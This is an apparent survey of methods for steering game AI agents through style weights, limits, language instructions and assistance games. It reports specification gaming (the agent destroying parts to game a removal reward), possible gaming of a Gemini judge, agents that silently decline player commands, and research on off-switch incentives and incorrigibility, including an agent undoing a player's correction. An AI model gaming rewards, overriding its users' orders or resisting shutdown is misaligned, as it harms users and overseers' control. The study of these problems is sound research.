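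These tests set the weight at about 95% of its maximum (or minimum, for avoiding the Skykiller). When the researchers varied the weight across its range, the melee win rate fell from near 1.0 to 0.4 as the agent relied more on the spear. The 0.4 is far below the 0.83 in the main test, so either the last few per cent of the range have a large effect or the two tests differed in some other way. A player who insists on the spear will lose fights that the agent could have won, and Capobianco and colleagues leave that choice to the user.

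Learning many styles weakened the agent surprisingly little. A specialist trained only on melee won 86% of its fights, against 83% for the general agent. The shock-damage specialist had a higher style score than the general agent (0.56 against 0.41) but won only 71% of its fights, against 99%. The researchers suggest that practising other styles teaches the network useful things about the game and makes it explore more.

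### Blasting the parts off

When a user requested a part-removal style, the agent removed about twice as many parts as it did under other styles. However, the reward counted a part as removed whether the agent detached it or destroyed it. The agent learned to fire the Skykiller's explosive ammunition, which often blew off several parts at once. This wouldn't help a player who wanted the parts intact, and increasing the weight would only produce more of it. This is a case of specification gaming, and whoever writes the reward has to fix it.

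The same styles also seem to have made unusually many fights against the three weakest machines run out of time, including 57 of 1,140 against the Burrower, which has only 95 health points. The researchers think the agent chased these machines around looking for the perfect shot because removing a part was worth so much more than defeating them.

### Changing style in the middle of a fight

The requested style never changed during a training fight, but the trained agent could handle such a change. The researchers tested every switch between two of the six weapons, changing the request when the machine's health fell below half. The agent selected the new weapon after an average of 3.5 steps, or 0.7 seconds, and its win rate and style score both stayed close to 1.

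A script made all these switches without a player involved, so the tests don't show whether people can pick a useful style in the middle of a fight or find the right setting in time. Weapon choice is also among the simplest styles to switch, because the agent only has to select another weapon. With the weights fixed in training, the agent also has no reason to prepare for a player changing them. A guard trained this way might use up its arrows while playing aggressively and have none left when the player asks it to shoot from hiding.

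The agent also coped with some situations it had not practised. Against three machines left out of training, it won 88% to 95% of its fights, with style scores of 0.71 to 0.77. One of the three, the Dreadwing, flies, unlike any of the 19 training machines. The agent did much worse against two strong machines at once. Its win rate fell from 75% against one Thunderjaw to 23% against two, and from 93% against one Specter Prime to 33% against two.

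Training also included almost no requests for two styles at once. The researchers tried all 16 workable pairings of an element with a weapon or trap. The requested weapon or trap did more damage than any other in 15 pairings, and the requested element did more than any other element in 12. In the remaining cases, the requested option came second. If two requests conflict, the agent tends to follow the one that brings the higher return, which may not be the one the player cares about more.

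### Tyres, fuel and elbow room

In Gran Turismo 7, two of the weights control how strongly the agent saves tyres and fuel. At the strongest settings, saving either tyres or fuel let the car go up to 60% longer before a pit stop, but slowed each lap by two to three seconds. The researchers measured this with one car on one track, with tyre wear or fuel use sped up.

Whether saving tyres is worthwhile depends on the race. Suppose the tyres normally last 10 laps and the strongest setting stretches them to 16. In a 16-lap race, the driver avoids one stop but loses 32 to 48 seconds on the track, which saves time overall only if a stop takes longer than that. With a negative weight on tyre saving, the agent began to drift, deliberately sliding the car through corners.

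The user sets aggressiveness differently, by choosing two distances in metres, one lengthwise and one sideways. The agent incurs a penalty whenever it comes closer than that to another car. With a smaller sideways distance, the agent won more often but also collided more. A distance such as half a metre is easier to understand than a weight such as 0.4 because a player can picture it.

### Setting limits instead of weights

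Some preferences are easier to express as limits than as penalties. Ubisoft (2022) describes an agent that found its way across a complex map but kept jumping for no reason. A designer wants the agent to jump less but probably doesn't know what penalty per jump would achieve that.

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, first measured how hard it is to find such penalties. Their agent had to reach a goal in a small arena while looking at a marker at least 90% of the time. It also had to stay out of lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven values for each penalty, in every combination:

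| Requirements | Training runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | All met the requirement, and many also did well at the task |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 met both and did well at the task |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | None met all three and did well at the task |

Their alternative is for the designer to write a yes-or-no test for each behaviour, such as "the agent is standing in lava", and state the largest share of the time it may be true. Training then finds the penalties:

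1. The agent practises with the current penalties.
2. The program measures how often each behaviour occurs.
3. If a behaviour exceeds its limit, its penalty rises. If it stays below the limit, the penalty falls, but never below zero.
4. The agent practises again, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose the designer sets no style weight and instead requires the guard's quietness to average at least 0.5. At first the guard fights and scores 0.1, so the weight on quietness rises. Once it passes 0.375, bracing the door gives a higher weighted score, so quietness rises towards 0.9 and the weight falls again. The best solution is to fight in half the rounds and brace the door in the other half, which averages 0.5 for quietness and 0.85 for the task. Roy and colleagues note that the best policy under limits may need to choose at random in this way, which is never necessary when there is only a reward to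 maximise. A limit on the average still allows a noisy round at the worst moment, which might annoy the player.

The method handled each of five limits when they were applied one at a time. With all five at once, the agent kept within the limits but never reached the goal. The researchers fixed this by also requiring success in 99% of episodes and letting the weight of that requirement strengthen the ordinary task reward. The agent then met all the requirements. A similar agent also succeeded in a much larger map with four limits and an 80% success requirement.

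The designer sets these limits before training. Raising the limit on time in lava from 1% to 5% would require training the agent again, so a player can't use this method to change an agent's style during a game.

### What the user has to supply

Weights and limits require someone to define the style in code, but two other approaches learn it from examples. In *Generating Personas for Games with Multimodal Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023), each style has its own network that learns to distinguish recorded expert play from the agent's. The more the agent's actions resemble the recordings, the more reward it earns, and an adjustable input scales the reward for each style.

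Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning* used choices between clips to teach an agent a style, much as Christiano and colleagues used them to teach whole tasks. With the researchers acting as the designer, fifty comparisons were enough to teach an agent to steer a more natural path around two walls. But when style had too much weight, the agent ignored its goal and went to the spot farthest from the walls. Their prototype lets the designer set a minimum task score, and adjusts the style's weight during training to keep the agent above it. With the minimum at the agent's starting score of 150, the path barely changed. As the researchers lowered the minimum towards 110, the agent kept further from the walls. They had not yet tested the prototype with game designers.

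CARI's developers identified two weaknesses in it. Its range of styles might not include the ways people play, and even if it did, a user wouldn't know which weights reproduce them. *Automated Play-Testing Through RL Based Human-Like Play-Styles Generation* (Le Pelletier de Woillemont, Labory and Corruble, 2022) introduces CARMI, an agent whose user instead describes the style they want relative to other players. A setting of 0 for shooting means shooting as often as the average player on that level, and −1.96 means shooting as rarely as the 2.5% who shoot least. CARMI earns reward for moving closer to the target and loses some at the end for any distance that remains.

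This needed only summary figures, such as shots per turn, from 25 people on seven levels. On those levels, CARMI's range of styles matched people's better than CARI's did. On two new levels, CARMI's overall match was no better than CARI's by one measure and only slightly better by another. CARMI correctly predicted which groups of players would find the new levels easier and which harder, but the human win rates were very uncertain because they came from so few people.

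| Approach | What the user supplies | What someone must prepare | When the user can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capobianco and colleagues | A weight or a distance for each style | A reward for each style | At any moment during play |
| Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues, CARI | A weight for each event | A list of events and a range for each weight | Before each game |
| Le Pelletier de Woillemont and colleagues, CARMI | A target relative to other players | Summaries of people's games | Before each game |
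| Roy and colleagues | A limit for each behaviour | A yes-or-no test for each behaviour | Before training |
| Microsoft Research | Choices between clips and a minimum task score | An agent that can already do the task | During training |

Sony's agent is the only one of these tested with changes during play, but its user has to know which of the 18 weights to change and by how much. A command in ordinary words would be easier to give, if the agent could understand it.

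None of these methods helps a player who wants a style that nobody prepared. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) describes a possible solution, Residual-MPPI, which leaves the trained racing policy unchanged and adds a planner that adjusts its actions. It can change the agent's behaviour with as few as 100 laps of data, compared with 80,000 for an earlier method, though 100 laps at two minutes each still take more than three hours to drive.

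Sony AI's racing agent, GT Sophy, is already a permanent part of Gran Turismo 7. Since March 2025, players have been able to choose its cars and tracks, tune the cars, and set how quickly tyres and fuel run down. Sony AI does not list style weights among the options.

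## Can a player direct an agent in ordinary language?

A player can direct some agents in words instead of setting style weights. Researchers have trained game agents to act on written instructions since at least 2017, and some recent agents can handle wording that never appeared in their gameplay recordings.

### How words come to govern actions

Like a style weight, an instruction reaches the policy as an extra input alongside the observation. A network first turns the sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Training has to connect these numbers to events in the game, using recordings of people carrying out instructions, rewards for completing them, or both.

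The training data also has to include cases where the right action depends on the instruction. If every recording of the fort pairs "guard the door" with a guard standing in the doorway, a network can learn to stand in the doorway whatever the instruction is. It has to use the instruction only if other recordings pair the same scene with "guard the window" and a guard who walks to the window.

Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa (2017), in *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning*, used rewards. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb, jump and cross a room before earning any points, so ordinary reinforcement learning gets almost nowhere. The researchers trained their agent in two stages:

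1. They played through the game several times, and a program labelled 15,000 images with the commands they satisfied, out of 18 commands such as "Climb up the ladder". A network then learned to turn a pair of consecutive images into ten numbers and a command into another ten. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results should give a positive total if the images fulfil the command, and a negative one otherwise.
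2. The agent then played with a list of commands, receiving one at a time. When the total for the current command became positive, the agent earned a small extra reward and moved on to the next command.

If the lists had two numbers instead of ten, an image of the guard in the doorway might become (0.9, −0.4) and the command "stand in the doorway" might become (0.8, 0.1). Multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results gives 0.72 − 0.04 = 0.68, so the command counts as done. If "go to the window" is (−0.5, 0.7), the total is −0.45 − 0.28 = −0.73, so that command counts as not yet done.

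After 10 million frames of training, the instructed agent scored 500 points, compared with 0.1 for the same kind of learning algorithm without instructions. After 60 million frames, it scored 3,500. The commands followed a fixed walkthrough written by the researchers, so they helped the agent learn the game but didn't let a player change its plans. Good advice can also become outdated. In an earlier experiment with the game Breakout, an extra reward for keeping the paddle under the ball more than tripled the agent's early scores, but the agent eventually did worse than one without the reward. Kaplan and colleagues explain that the ball later moves too fast for the paddle to follow.

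### Following orders and winning

Hu, Gong and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions*, used recordings of pairs of people playing their version of MiniRTS, a small strategy game. Each pair shared an army. One person wrote instructions but couldn't control the units. The other controlled the units and was told to follow the instructions without worrying about winning. Over 5,392 games, the pairs produced 76,045 instructions, two thirds of them unique, including "Send all but 1 peasant to mine" and "If attacked retreat south".

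The researchers then used behavioural cloning to train one network for each role. The instructor network chose from the 500 most common instructions, and the executor network chose an action for every unit. They tested several ways of feeding the instructions to the executor, each against an agent that copied people's actions without using language.

| What the executor received | Wins | Losses | Draws |
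|---|---|---|---|
| No instructions | 41.2% | 40.7% | 18.1% |
| Each instruction as a single symbol | 49.6% | 37.9% | 12.5% |
| The words without their order | 54.2% | 33.9% | 11.9% |
| The words in order | 57.9% | 30.5% | 11.7% |

An executor that treats each sentence as a single symbol has to learn "build 2 dragons" and "build 3 dragons" separately. An executor that processes the individual words can apply what it learned from one instruction to the other, and can use word order to distinguish attacking a dragon with an archer from attacking an archer with a dragon. The best executor received the five latest instructions, because some units may still be following an earlier order, such as to keep scouting. With only the latest instruction, it won 52.9% of games.

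The executor sometimes acted without any instruction, partly because people had done so. The win rates show that language helped organise the agents' play, but they don't measure how well the executor would obey a person, because another network gave all the orders in these tests.

Reinforcement learning could make a cloned executor stronger, but an agent trained only to win may learn to ignore orders. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 method that trains an agent to win while limiting how far it departs from recorded human responses to commands. The paper's own agent uses no human recordings and plays MicroRTS, another small strategy game. It accepts 16 fixed commands instead of free language. Each command has a test, such as whether the agent built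 the requested type of army. If the agent passes a command's test less than 80% of the time, training gives that command more weight, much as Roy and colleagues' method raises a penalty when a behaviour exceeds its limit.

The researchers then compared otherwise identical games with and without a command. The command for heavy units raised their share of the new army from 0% to 100%. The command to attack had a 79% success rate in training but didn't measurably change where the army went. The command to harass the enemy with workers gave a similar result. An agent can apparently succeed at a command by doing what it would have done anyway, so a high success rate doesn't prove that the player controls it.

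### From SIMA 1 to SIMA 2

Google DeepMind's SIMA 1 (2024) was a single agent that followed hundreds of short instructions, such as "Go to the campfire", across many 3D games. It learned language only from the labels on its gameplay recordings, so it was limited to their vocabulary. It couldn't answer the player because it could only output key presses and mouse movements.

The SIMA Team announced SIMA 2, the successor to SIMA, in November 2025. It is built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a fast version of Google's Gemini model, which already processes text and images. SIMA 2 receives recent images from the screen, the current instruction, and a record of earlier instructions and its own earlier words. It writes text in a fixed format, and a program converts part of this text into mouse actions and key presses, with 96 keys available. The rest can be a reply to the player or internal reasoning that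 guides its next actions.

Models that have learned about games only from text and pictures play them poorly. Without gameplay training, Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of the SIMA Team's automatically scored tasks, and the more capable Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. SIMA 2 was therefore trained on recordings of people playing. Some recordings included instructions that a setter gave live, and others included descriptions that the players added afterwards. The team cut most recordings into short stretches, each with one instruction.

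Such recordings contain hardly any reasoning or conversation, because people rarely write down their thoughts while playing. The team therefore picked a fairly small number of good recordings and had Gemini Pro add reasoning and replies that fitted the scene and the actions. The result, which they call bridge data, includes moments when the agent does nothing, so that the agent learns to stop once it has finished. Gemini writes the reasoning afterwards, so it may not match the player's own.

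In the next stage, reinforcement learning, each gameplay task consisted of a saved game state, an instruction and a program that checks whether the agent succeeded. To find these tasks, the team put contractors at random points in a game and asked them what a player could do nearby. The team also ran the checking programs over recordings of human play to find moments when someone had completed something, then started the task from a nearby moment. It dropped tasks that people couldn't finish within the time limit. In other tasks, the agent answered questions about a screenshot and earned reward for correct answers.

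Training on gameplay can erase a language model's existing knowledge, so SIMA 2's training also included Gemini's ordinary training data. This worked fairly well, though SIMA 2 still scored about 15% lower than the original Gemini model on a mathematics benchmark and 20% lower on a science benchmark.

### What SIMA 2 can act on

The team demonstrated a wide range of instructions:

| What the user gave | What SIMA 2 did |
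|---|---|
| "Go to the house colored like a ripe tomato" | Worked out that this meant the red house and went there |
| Directions to an upper floor, through a room and down a hall to a headset | Followed each step and reported its progress |
| Instructions in French, German or Mandarin | Carried them out, although its gameplay training used only English |
| Emojis of an axe and a tree | Interpreted them as a request to chop down a tree |
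| A sketch of a tree and a request to find one and interact with it appropriately | Found a tree and chopped it down |
| A request to find out what some egg-shaped objects were made of | Went to one, read the text on the screen and reported plants containing carbon |

Much of this range comes from Gemini, since the gameplay recordings contain no Mandarin commands. The examples show what the agent can do, but not how often it succeeds.

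SIMA 2 can also ask a question when a request is ambiguous, though the team gives no figures on how often it asks or whether it asks at the right times. If the fort had two doors, the agent should ask which one the player meant by "Guard the door." But if a raider is already running at one of them, the agent should probably block that door before asking.

### Practising with Gemini as the teacher

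SIMA 2 can also practise in a game for which nobody has recorded instructions. One Gemini model sets a task that the agent can probably achieve, based on the current situation. Another scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The score depends on whether the agent completed the task and avoided unnecessary actions. The team adjusted the scoring prompt until the results agreed with people's choices between pairs of recordings. SIMA 2 then trains on its scored attempts, and the task-setting model can concentrate on tasks that still score badly.

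The team tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on. The agent initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of the tasks on a fixed list. After several rounds, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average was higher than that of people who had played for several hours. These scores may overstate its improvement, because the same Gemini model both rewarded the agent and measured its progress. The agent could have learned to get high scores from that model without getting better at the tasks, as agents did with frozen reward models in Atari.

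A second experiment in ASKA offers better evidence. After the agent had practised on tasks that Gemini chose, the researchers gave it instructions themselves. Within an hour it built a shelter and got much further through the game than the original SIMA 2. The agent also practised in city scenes made by Genie 3, a model that generates interactive scenes, and this practice raised its scores on most tasks in natural landscapes made by the same model.

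### Thinking while the game runs

Language models take time to write, and the game continues while they do. Suppose a model controls a guard and needs two seconds to write a line of reasoning, but a raider can cross the hall in one. If the model reasons before every move, the raider gets in. The SIMA Team chose Flash-Lite over the more capable Gemini Pro because of this time pressure, which also limits how much of the past SIMA 2 can take into account.

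The usual approach is to have a slow model set goals for a fast controller. In one experiment, Gemini Pro received the recent video at intervals and wrote instructions for SIMA 2. Each time, it also wrote a summary for its next turn, which served as a longer memory. Together, the two models built a campfire by following a complicated diagram. They also played a guessing game in which the agent explored the world and asked the user questions to find out which object they had in mind.

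Another test began with "From now on, do the opposite of what I tell you". SIMA 2 alone usually acts on the latest instruction, but the combined system kept applying this rule. It stayed on the ground when the user said "Jump", and when the user finished with "Was nice to play!", it replied that it had not enjoyed the game. The user may have meant this as a joke, but a system that treats every remark as an order can also misinterpret a polite goodbye.

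But under this arrangement, a goal can go out of date before the slow model sets the next one. Suppose it sets a new goal for the guard every five seconds, and a raider reaches the window one second after the goal becomes "stand in the doorway". The window then stays unguarded for four seconds. A broader goal such as "keep raiders out" avoids this, provided the fast controller can pursue it.

Other systems divide the work in similar ways. In *Semantically Aligned Task Decomposition in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a language model plays MiniRTS by telling an agent which units to build. The agent was trained to follow written commands. In KRAFTON's PUBG Ally, a behaviour tree handles the aiming and shooting.

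A language model can also write the fast controller. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four Gemini agents a single goal, to defeat the Ender Dragon. The agents wrote 2,783 programs that controlled their characters through a software library, and coordinated through the game's chat. They killed the dragon after 27 hours and 605 deaths. One sentence can evidently guide more than a day of play, but the researchers never intervened, so the run doesn't show how well a player could redirect such a team halfway through. Google DeepMind's website still presented SIMA 2 as its current SIMA agent in early November 2026.

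### Choosing a convention with a sentence

An instruction can also determine which convention an agent learns. Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, illustrate this with a game for two players, Alice and Bob. Five balls are worth 1 or −1 point each. Alice can see their values but can only say a number from 1 to 5. Bob can't see the values, and either picks a ball or ends the game. Any ball he picks goes back on the table, now worth −1. Most people would expect Bob to pick the ball that Alice names, and to stop when she repeats a number. Agents trained through self-play can just as easily learn a code in which "two" means the fifth ball.

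Their method, InstructRL, gives a language model the instruction "I should select the same number as my partner" and asks how likely each of Bob's actions is. In the version they used here, Bob then chooses the action with the highest total of

Q(a) + λ log p(a)

Here Q(a) is Bob's expected return from action a, p(a) is the probability the language model gives that action, and λ sets how much weight the instruction gets. This resembles piKL, but uses the language model's suggestion instead of a policy cloned from human games.

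In the fort, the instruction might be "Keep left on the stairs". With λ = 0.25, as in the ball game, the totals could look like this:

| Situation | Action | Q | p | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs clear | Keep left | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.44 |
| Stairs clear | Keep right | 0.52 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Barrel on the left | Keep left | 0.05 | 0.8 | −0.01 |
| Barrel on the left | Keep right | 0.52 | 0.2 | 0.12 |

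When the stairs are clear, the two sides are about equally good, so the guard follows the instruction, but it keeps right despite the instruction when a barrel is in the way. In the ball game, the language model was given only Alice's latest number and couldn't determine when to stop, so the agent learned that through reinforcement learning. All ten training runs ended with the convention that people would expect.

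Hu and Sadigh also trained Hanabi agents with two opposite instructions. One told the agent to play the cards whose colour its partner had named, and the other to play those whose number its partner had named. With copies of themselves, these agents scored almost as well as one trained without instructions. Ten people then played one game with each of three agents:

| Agent | Average score | Games lost early |
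|---|---|---|
| Trained without an instruction | 9.8 | 5 of 10 |
| Trained with an instruction that the player hadn't seen | 7.8 | 6 of 10 |
| Trained with an instruction that the player had seen | 18.7 | 1 of 10 |

Training an agent with an instruction helped only when the player knew the instruction. The instruction helped by telling the player what to expect, which suggests that a game could improve teamwork by describing an agent's habits. The experiment doesn't show whether describing the ordinary agent would have helped as much, and ten games per condition is very few.

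The instruction stays fixed throughout training, so a player can't use this method to change the convention during a game. When Hu and Sadigh added the language model's suggestions to an already trained agent, the agent played worse with copies of itself and coordinated hardly any better with agents that followed the instruction.

### Commands that an agent can decline

Honor of Kings is a mobile game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Players often coordinate by dragging a signal onto a small map. *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes agents from Tencent that both send and receive these signals. A program turns each signal into a meta-command, which consists of a location, something to do there, and a time limit of 20 seconds. People finish about 80% of such plans within that time.

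The agents send signals too. One network learned from expert games to predict where a good player would go next, and the system displays its predictions to human teammates as ordinary signals. Another network carries out the commands. Besides the usual game rewards, it earned a reward in training for each step closer to the commanded location:

extra reward = distance before the step − distance after it

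A third network, the selector, estimates how much reward each available command would bring, giving reward earned after the agent arrives twice the weight of reward earned on the way. The agent follows the command with the highest estimate, which may be its own. When it accepts a player's command, it uses only the location and chooses what to do there based on its training. For example, if it accepts a signal to attack the dragon, it goes to the dragon but may do something other than attack.

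Thirty experienced players tested the agents against a fixed team of five agents. The participants didn't know which kind of agent they had as teammates. The win rates were:

| How the agents chose what to do | 1 player from the top 30%, 4 agents | 1 player from the top 1%, 4 agents | 2 players from the top 1%, 3 agents | 3 players from the top 1%, 2 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed only their own plans | 23% | 42% | 26% | 8% |
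| Picked a command at random | 5% | 28% | 18% | 3% |
| Used the selector | 37% | 54% | 39% | 18% |

Agents that followed commands without weighing them did worse than agents that ignored them. Agents with the selector did best, and players also preferred them. These agents acted on 61% of commands from players outside the top 1% and 73% of commands from players in the top 1%, close to the 75% rate at which those top players acted on one another's commands.

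An agent should clearly decline an order it can't carry out. In MiniRTS, the instructor network sometimes ordered attacks with units the army didn't have, which made the executor play badly. Leenders and colleagues avoid this by allowing each command only when the game meets certain conditions.

An agent can also help by declining an instruction when it shares the player's goal and knows more than the player. Suppose the player is in the cellar and shouts "Stay at the door!" to a guard, but can't see a raider at the window. If the guard has a 90% chance of keeping the raiders out by going to the window and a 40% chance by staying, the player would probably want the guard to go.

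The same calculation goes wrong when the player gives an order for a reason other than winning. The player may have left the raider at the window for a friend who wants to practise fighting, and may not mind losing the round. Gao and colleagues' selector would still rate the order as bad, because its estimates are based entirely on the game's rewards. This rarely matters in a competitive match, since most players want to win, but it matters much more in a game like Minecraft, where players choose their own goals.

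An agent that silently declines an order also creates a risk, because a player who has told the guard to stay may come up the stairs expecting a safe doorway. Tencent's agents can signal where they plan to go but can't explain why. An agent that can talk, like SIMA 2, could say "Raider at the window, leaving the door", which would give the player time to call it back.

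## Can an agent work out what a player wants without being told?

An agent can sometimes infer a player's goal from ordinary play. A player who lays a rectangle of stone on the ground in Minecraft probably wants to build a house there, and a good human partner would start digging the foundation without being asked. In an assistance game, the human and the agent act separately towards a goal that only the human knows, while in shared control they both act through the same character or vehicle.

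### A goal that only the player knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines an assistance game as a game for two, a human and an agent, who always receive the same reward. At the start, chance draws a goal θ, which only the human sees. Both know how likely each goal was beforehand. At each step, the human takes an action a_H, the agent takes an action a_R, and both receive

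R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the current state of the game. The human's policy depends on s and θ. The agent's policy depends only on the history, meaning every state and action so far. The aim is to maximise the pair's expected return:

J = average of the sum over t of γᵗ⁻¹ R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ)

The average covers all possible goals and chance events. The player and the agent share the reward, so the player gains by revealing the goal and the agent gains by learning it. The designer therefore doesn't have to reward teaching or learning separately. Because the reward depends on the real goal, the agent can't get more of it by impressing the player, as it could if it were learning from live praise.

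Suppose the player and the agent are building a house, and the agent has put up a wall ten blocks long and four blocks high. Based on earlier houses, it gives a probability of 0.7 to the player wanting four blocks and 0.3 to three. The player then breaks one block in the top row. According to the agent's human model, a player who wants three blocks would do this now with a probability of 0.4, and a player who wants four would do it by accident with a probability of 0.02. Bayes' rule multiplies each belief by how strongly that goal predicted the action, then scales the results so that they add up to 1:

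| Wall the player wants | Belief before | Probability of breaking the block | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three blocks high | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.120 | 0.90 |
| Four blocks high | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.10 |

Suppose each correct change to the house scores 1 and each wrong one scores −1. Before the player broke one block in the top row, removing another block from that row had an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The expected score is now about 0.8, so the agent should remove the other nine blocks itself.

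This works only if the agent's model of the player is roughly right. If the agent puts the chance of an accident too high, at 0.2, the probability it gives to three blocks rises only to 0.46. Putting the block back is then worth 0.54 − 0.46 = 0.08, so the agent undoes the player's correction. The agent can also go wrong if its list of possible goals leaves out what the player wants. A player who wants battlements, with gaps along the top of the wall, might break the same block. If battlements aren't on the list, the agent would confidently remove the whole row.

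### When to wait, ask or obey

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) examine when an agent should let a human stop it. The agent can act immediately, do nothing, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the agent off. If the human allows an action exactly when it is good for them, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is better if the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

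*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An agent is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice, and estimates that its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the agent asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice says yes, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is instead −10 to 90, the agent already estimates a 90% chance that she wants the hotel. Asking is then worth 40.5, and booking without asking is worth 40. In a game, the interruption could bother the player enough to outweigh that gain of 0.5.

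The agent's reason to wait also weakens as the human makes more mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. An agent that is certain of the goal gains nothing by waiting, and does worse if the human might stop a good action.

Neth objects that the agent may misunderstand the answer. In the second hotel example, if the agent mishears yes as no, or no as yes, 2% of the time, asking is worth about 39.7 and booking without asking is worth 40, so the agent books without asking. Neth adds that some agents may not value information. A designer might want an agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, and such agents sometimes prefer not to learn more because the evidence could mislead them. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that an agent can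 also lose its incentive to obey a shutdown command if a programmer specifies the set of possible rewards incorrectly. Carey recommends looking for designs in which obedience depends on fewer assumptions, such as only that one small, verified module works correctly.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that if people sometimes give poor orders, an agent that infers their preferences with a correct model can do better than one that always obeys. In simulations where the model left out something the human cared about, the agent disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. When the model included irrelevant features, the agent was more obedient and still did better than a blindly obedient one. They therefore recommend a model with too many features over one with too few.

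They also propose a check in which the agent obeys its first ten orders, whatever it thinks of them, and tests whether its model can explain each one. If it often can't, the model is probably missing something, and the agent keeps obeying. In the simulations with missing features, agents with this check did better than agents without it. In the wall example, an order to break every second block would suggest that the agent's list of goals is incomplete.

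Even an agent with the right list of goals can be impossible to correct in time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a task in which two blocks already stand one on top of the other, and a human and then a robot each add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side. Shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The robot interprets the human's move as if the human were building alone. If it starts out more than two-thirds sure of B, a human who wants A can't get it:

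- If the human places a block at the side, the robot reasons that a person who wants A would always do this and a person who wants B would do it half the time. Its belief in A might rise from 0.2 to 0.33. That is still below one half, so it puts its own block on top and completes B.
- If the human places a block on top, A is no longer possible, and the robot completes B by adding a block at the side.

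Lazarski and Fernández Fisac address this by having the robot treat the move as a deliberate signal. A person who wants B can show it by placing the top block first, which takes no extra work because B needs that block anyway. The robot therefore takes a side block to mean A. They prove that one round of this reasoning is enough to find the best joint strategy in games where players can send signals that take no extra work. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues had already found similar teaching behaviour in the solutions to larger assistance games in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). However, the 2026 tests were calculations without human participants. A real player who wants B might place the side block first without thinking, and this robot would then build towards A.

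A player also has to see a mistake to correct it. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies when an agent that shares the human's goal would choose an action that leaves the human less informed than another action would. For example, the guard in the fort might close a shutter through which the player was watching the yard.

### Building houses in Minecraft

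Most earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) scaled the idea up to a Minecraft building task with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The building area is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and each position can hold one of ten block types, including air. The goals are houses that people designed for an earlier project. Only the human can see the goal, which appears as a transparent blueprint. Both the human and the agent can move, place blocks and break them. Each correct change adds 1 to both their scores, and each wrong one subtracts 1. Some jobs, such as digging a foundation, require little knowledge of the house, while others, such as adding decorations, require a lot.

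The researchers first tried PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a human model as the agent's partner. PPO easily learned to build houses it could see, but when the goal was hidden, it learned to build almost nothing. Early in training, the agent places most blocks wrongly. If 30% of its blocks are right, each block earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, while standing still earns 0. The reward also depends on the human's actions, which makes it harder for the agent to tell when its own guesses have helped. PPO has to learn both to predict the house and to act on its predictions from this single noisy reward.

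To reduce the noise, the researchers tried rewarding the agent only for its own actions and added a training term that encouraged it to place correct blocks. With both changes, the agent built 7% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that the first change could be dangerous because the agent may learn to stop the player from acting so that it can do the work itself. For example, if a wall needs 20 blocks, the agent earns 20 points under the shared reward no matter who places them. If only its own blocks count, it earns 10 points by sharing the work equally and 20 by preventing the player from placing any.

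AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go through self-play, and uses a network with memory and four outputs:

| Output | What it estimates | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which action the agent should take | The actions that the search preferred |
| Value | The reward still to come | The reward that the pair went on to earn |
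| Goal | The probability of each block type at each position | The real blueprint, which the training program knows |
| Human action | What the human will do next | What the human model did next |

AlphaZero needs only the first two, because the rules of chess determine the next position and the winner. In an assistance game, the next state depends on what the human does, and the reward depends on the hidden goal. AssistanceZero uses the other two outputs to fill these gaps as it looks ahead:

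1. The search picks an action a for the agent after history h. It chooses the one with the highest total of Q(h, a) + c × π(a | h) × √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Here Q is the average return found so far, π is the policy output, N(h) is the number of actions already tried from this point, and N(h, a) is the number of times the search tried this one. The constant c sets how strongly the search favours actions that it has rarely tried.
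2. It draws a human action from the network's prediction.
3. It works out the next state and estimates the reward from the predicted goal. Placing a block that is 70% likely to be right is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.
4. It continues until it reaches a new situation, asks the network for that situation's value, and uses the result to update the averages for the actions that led there.

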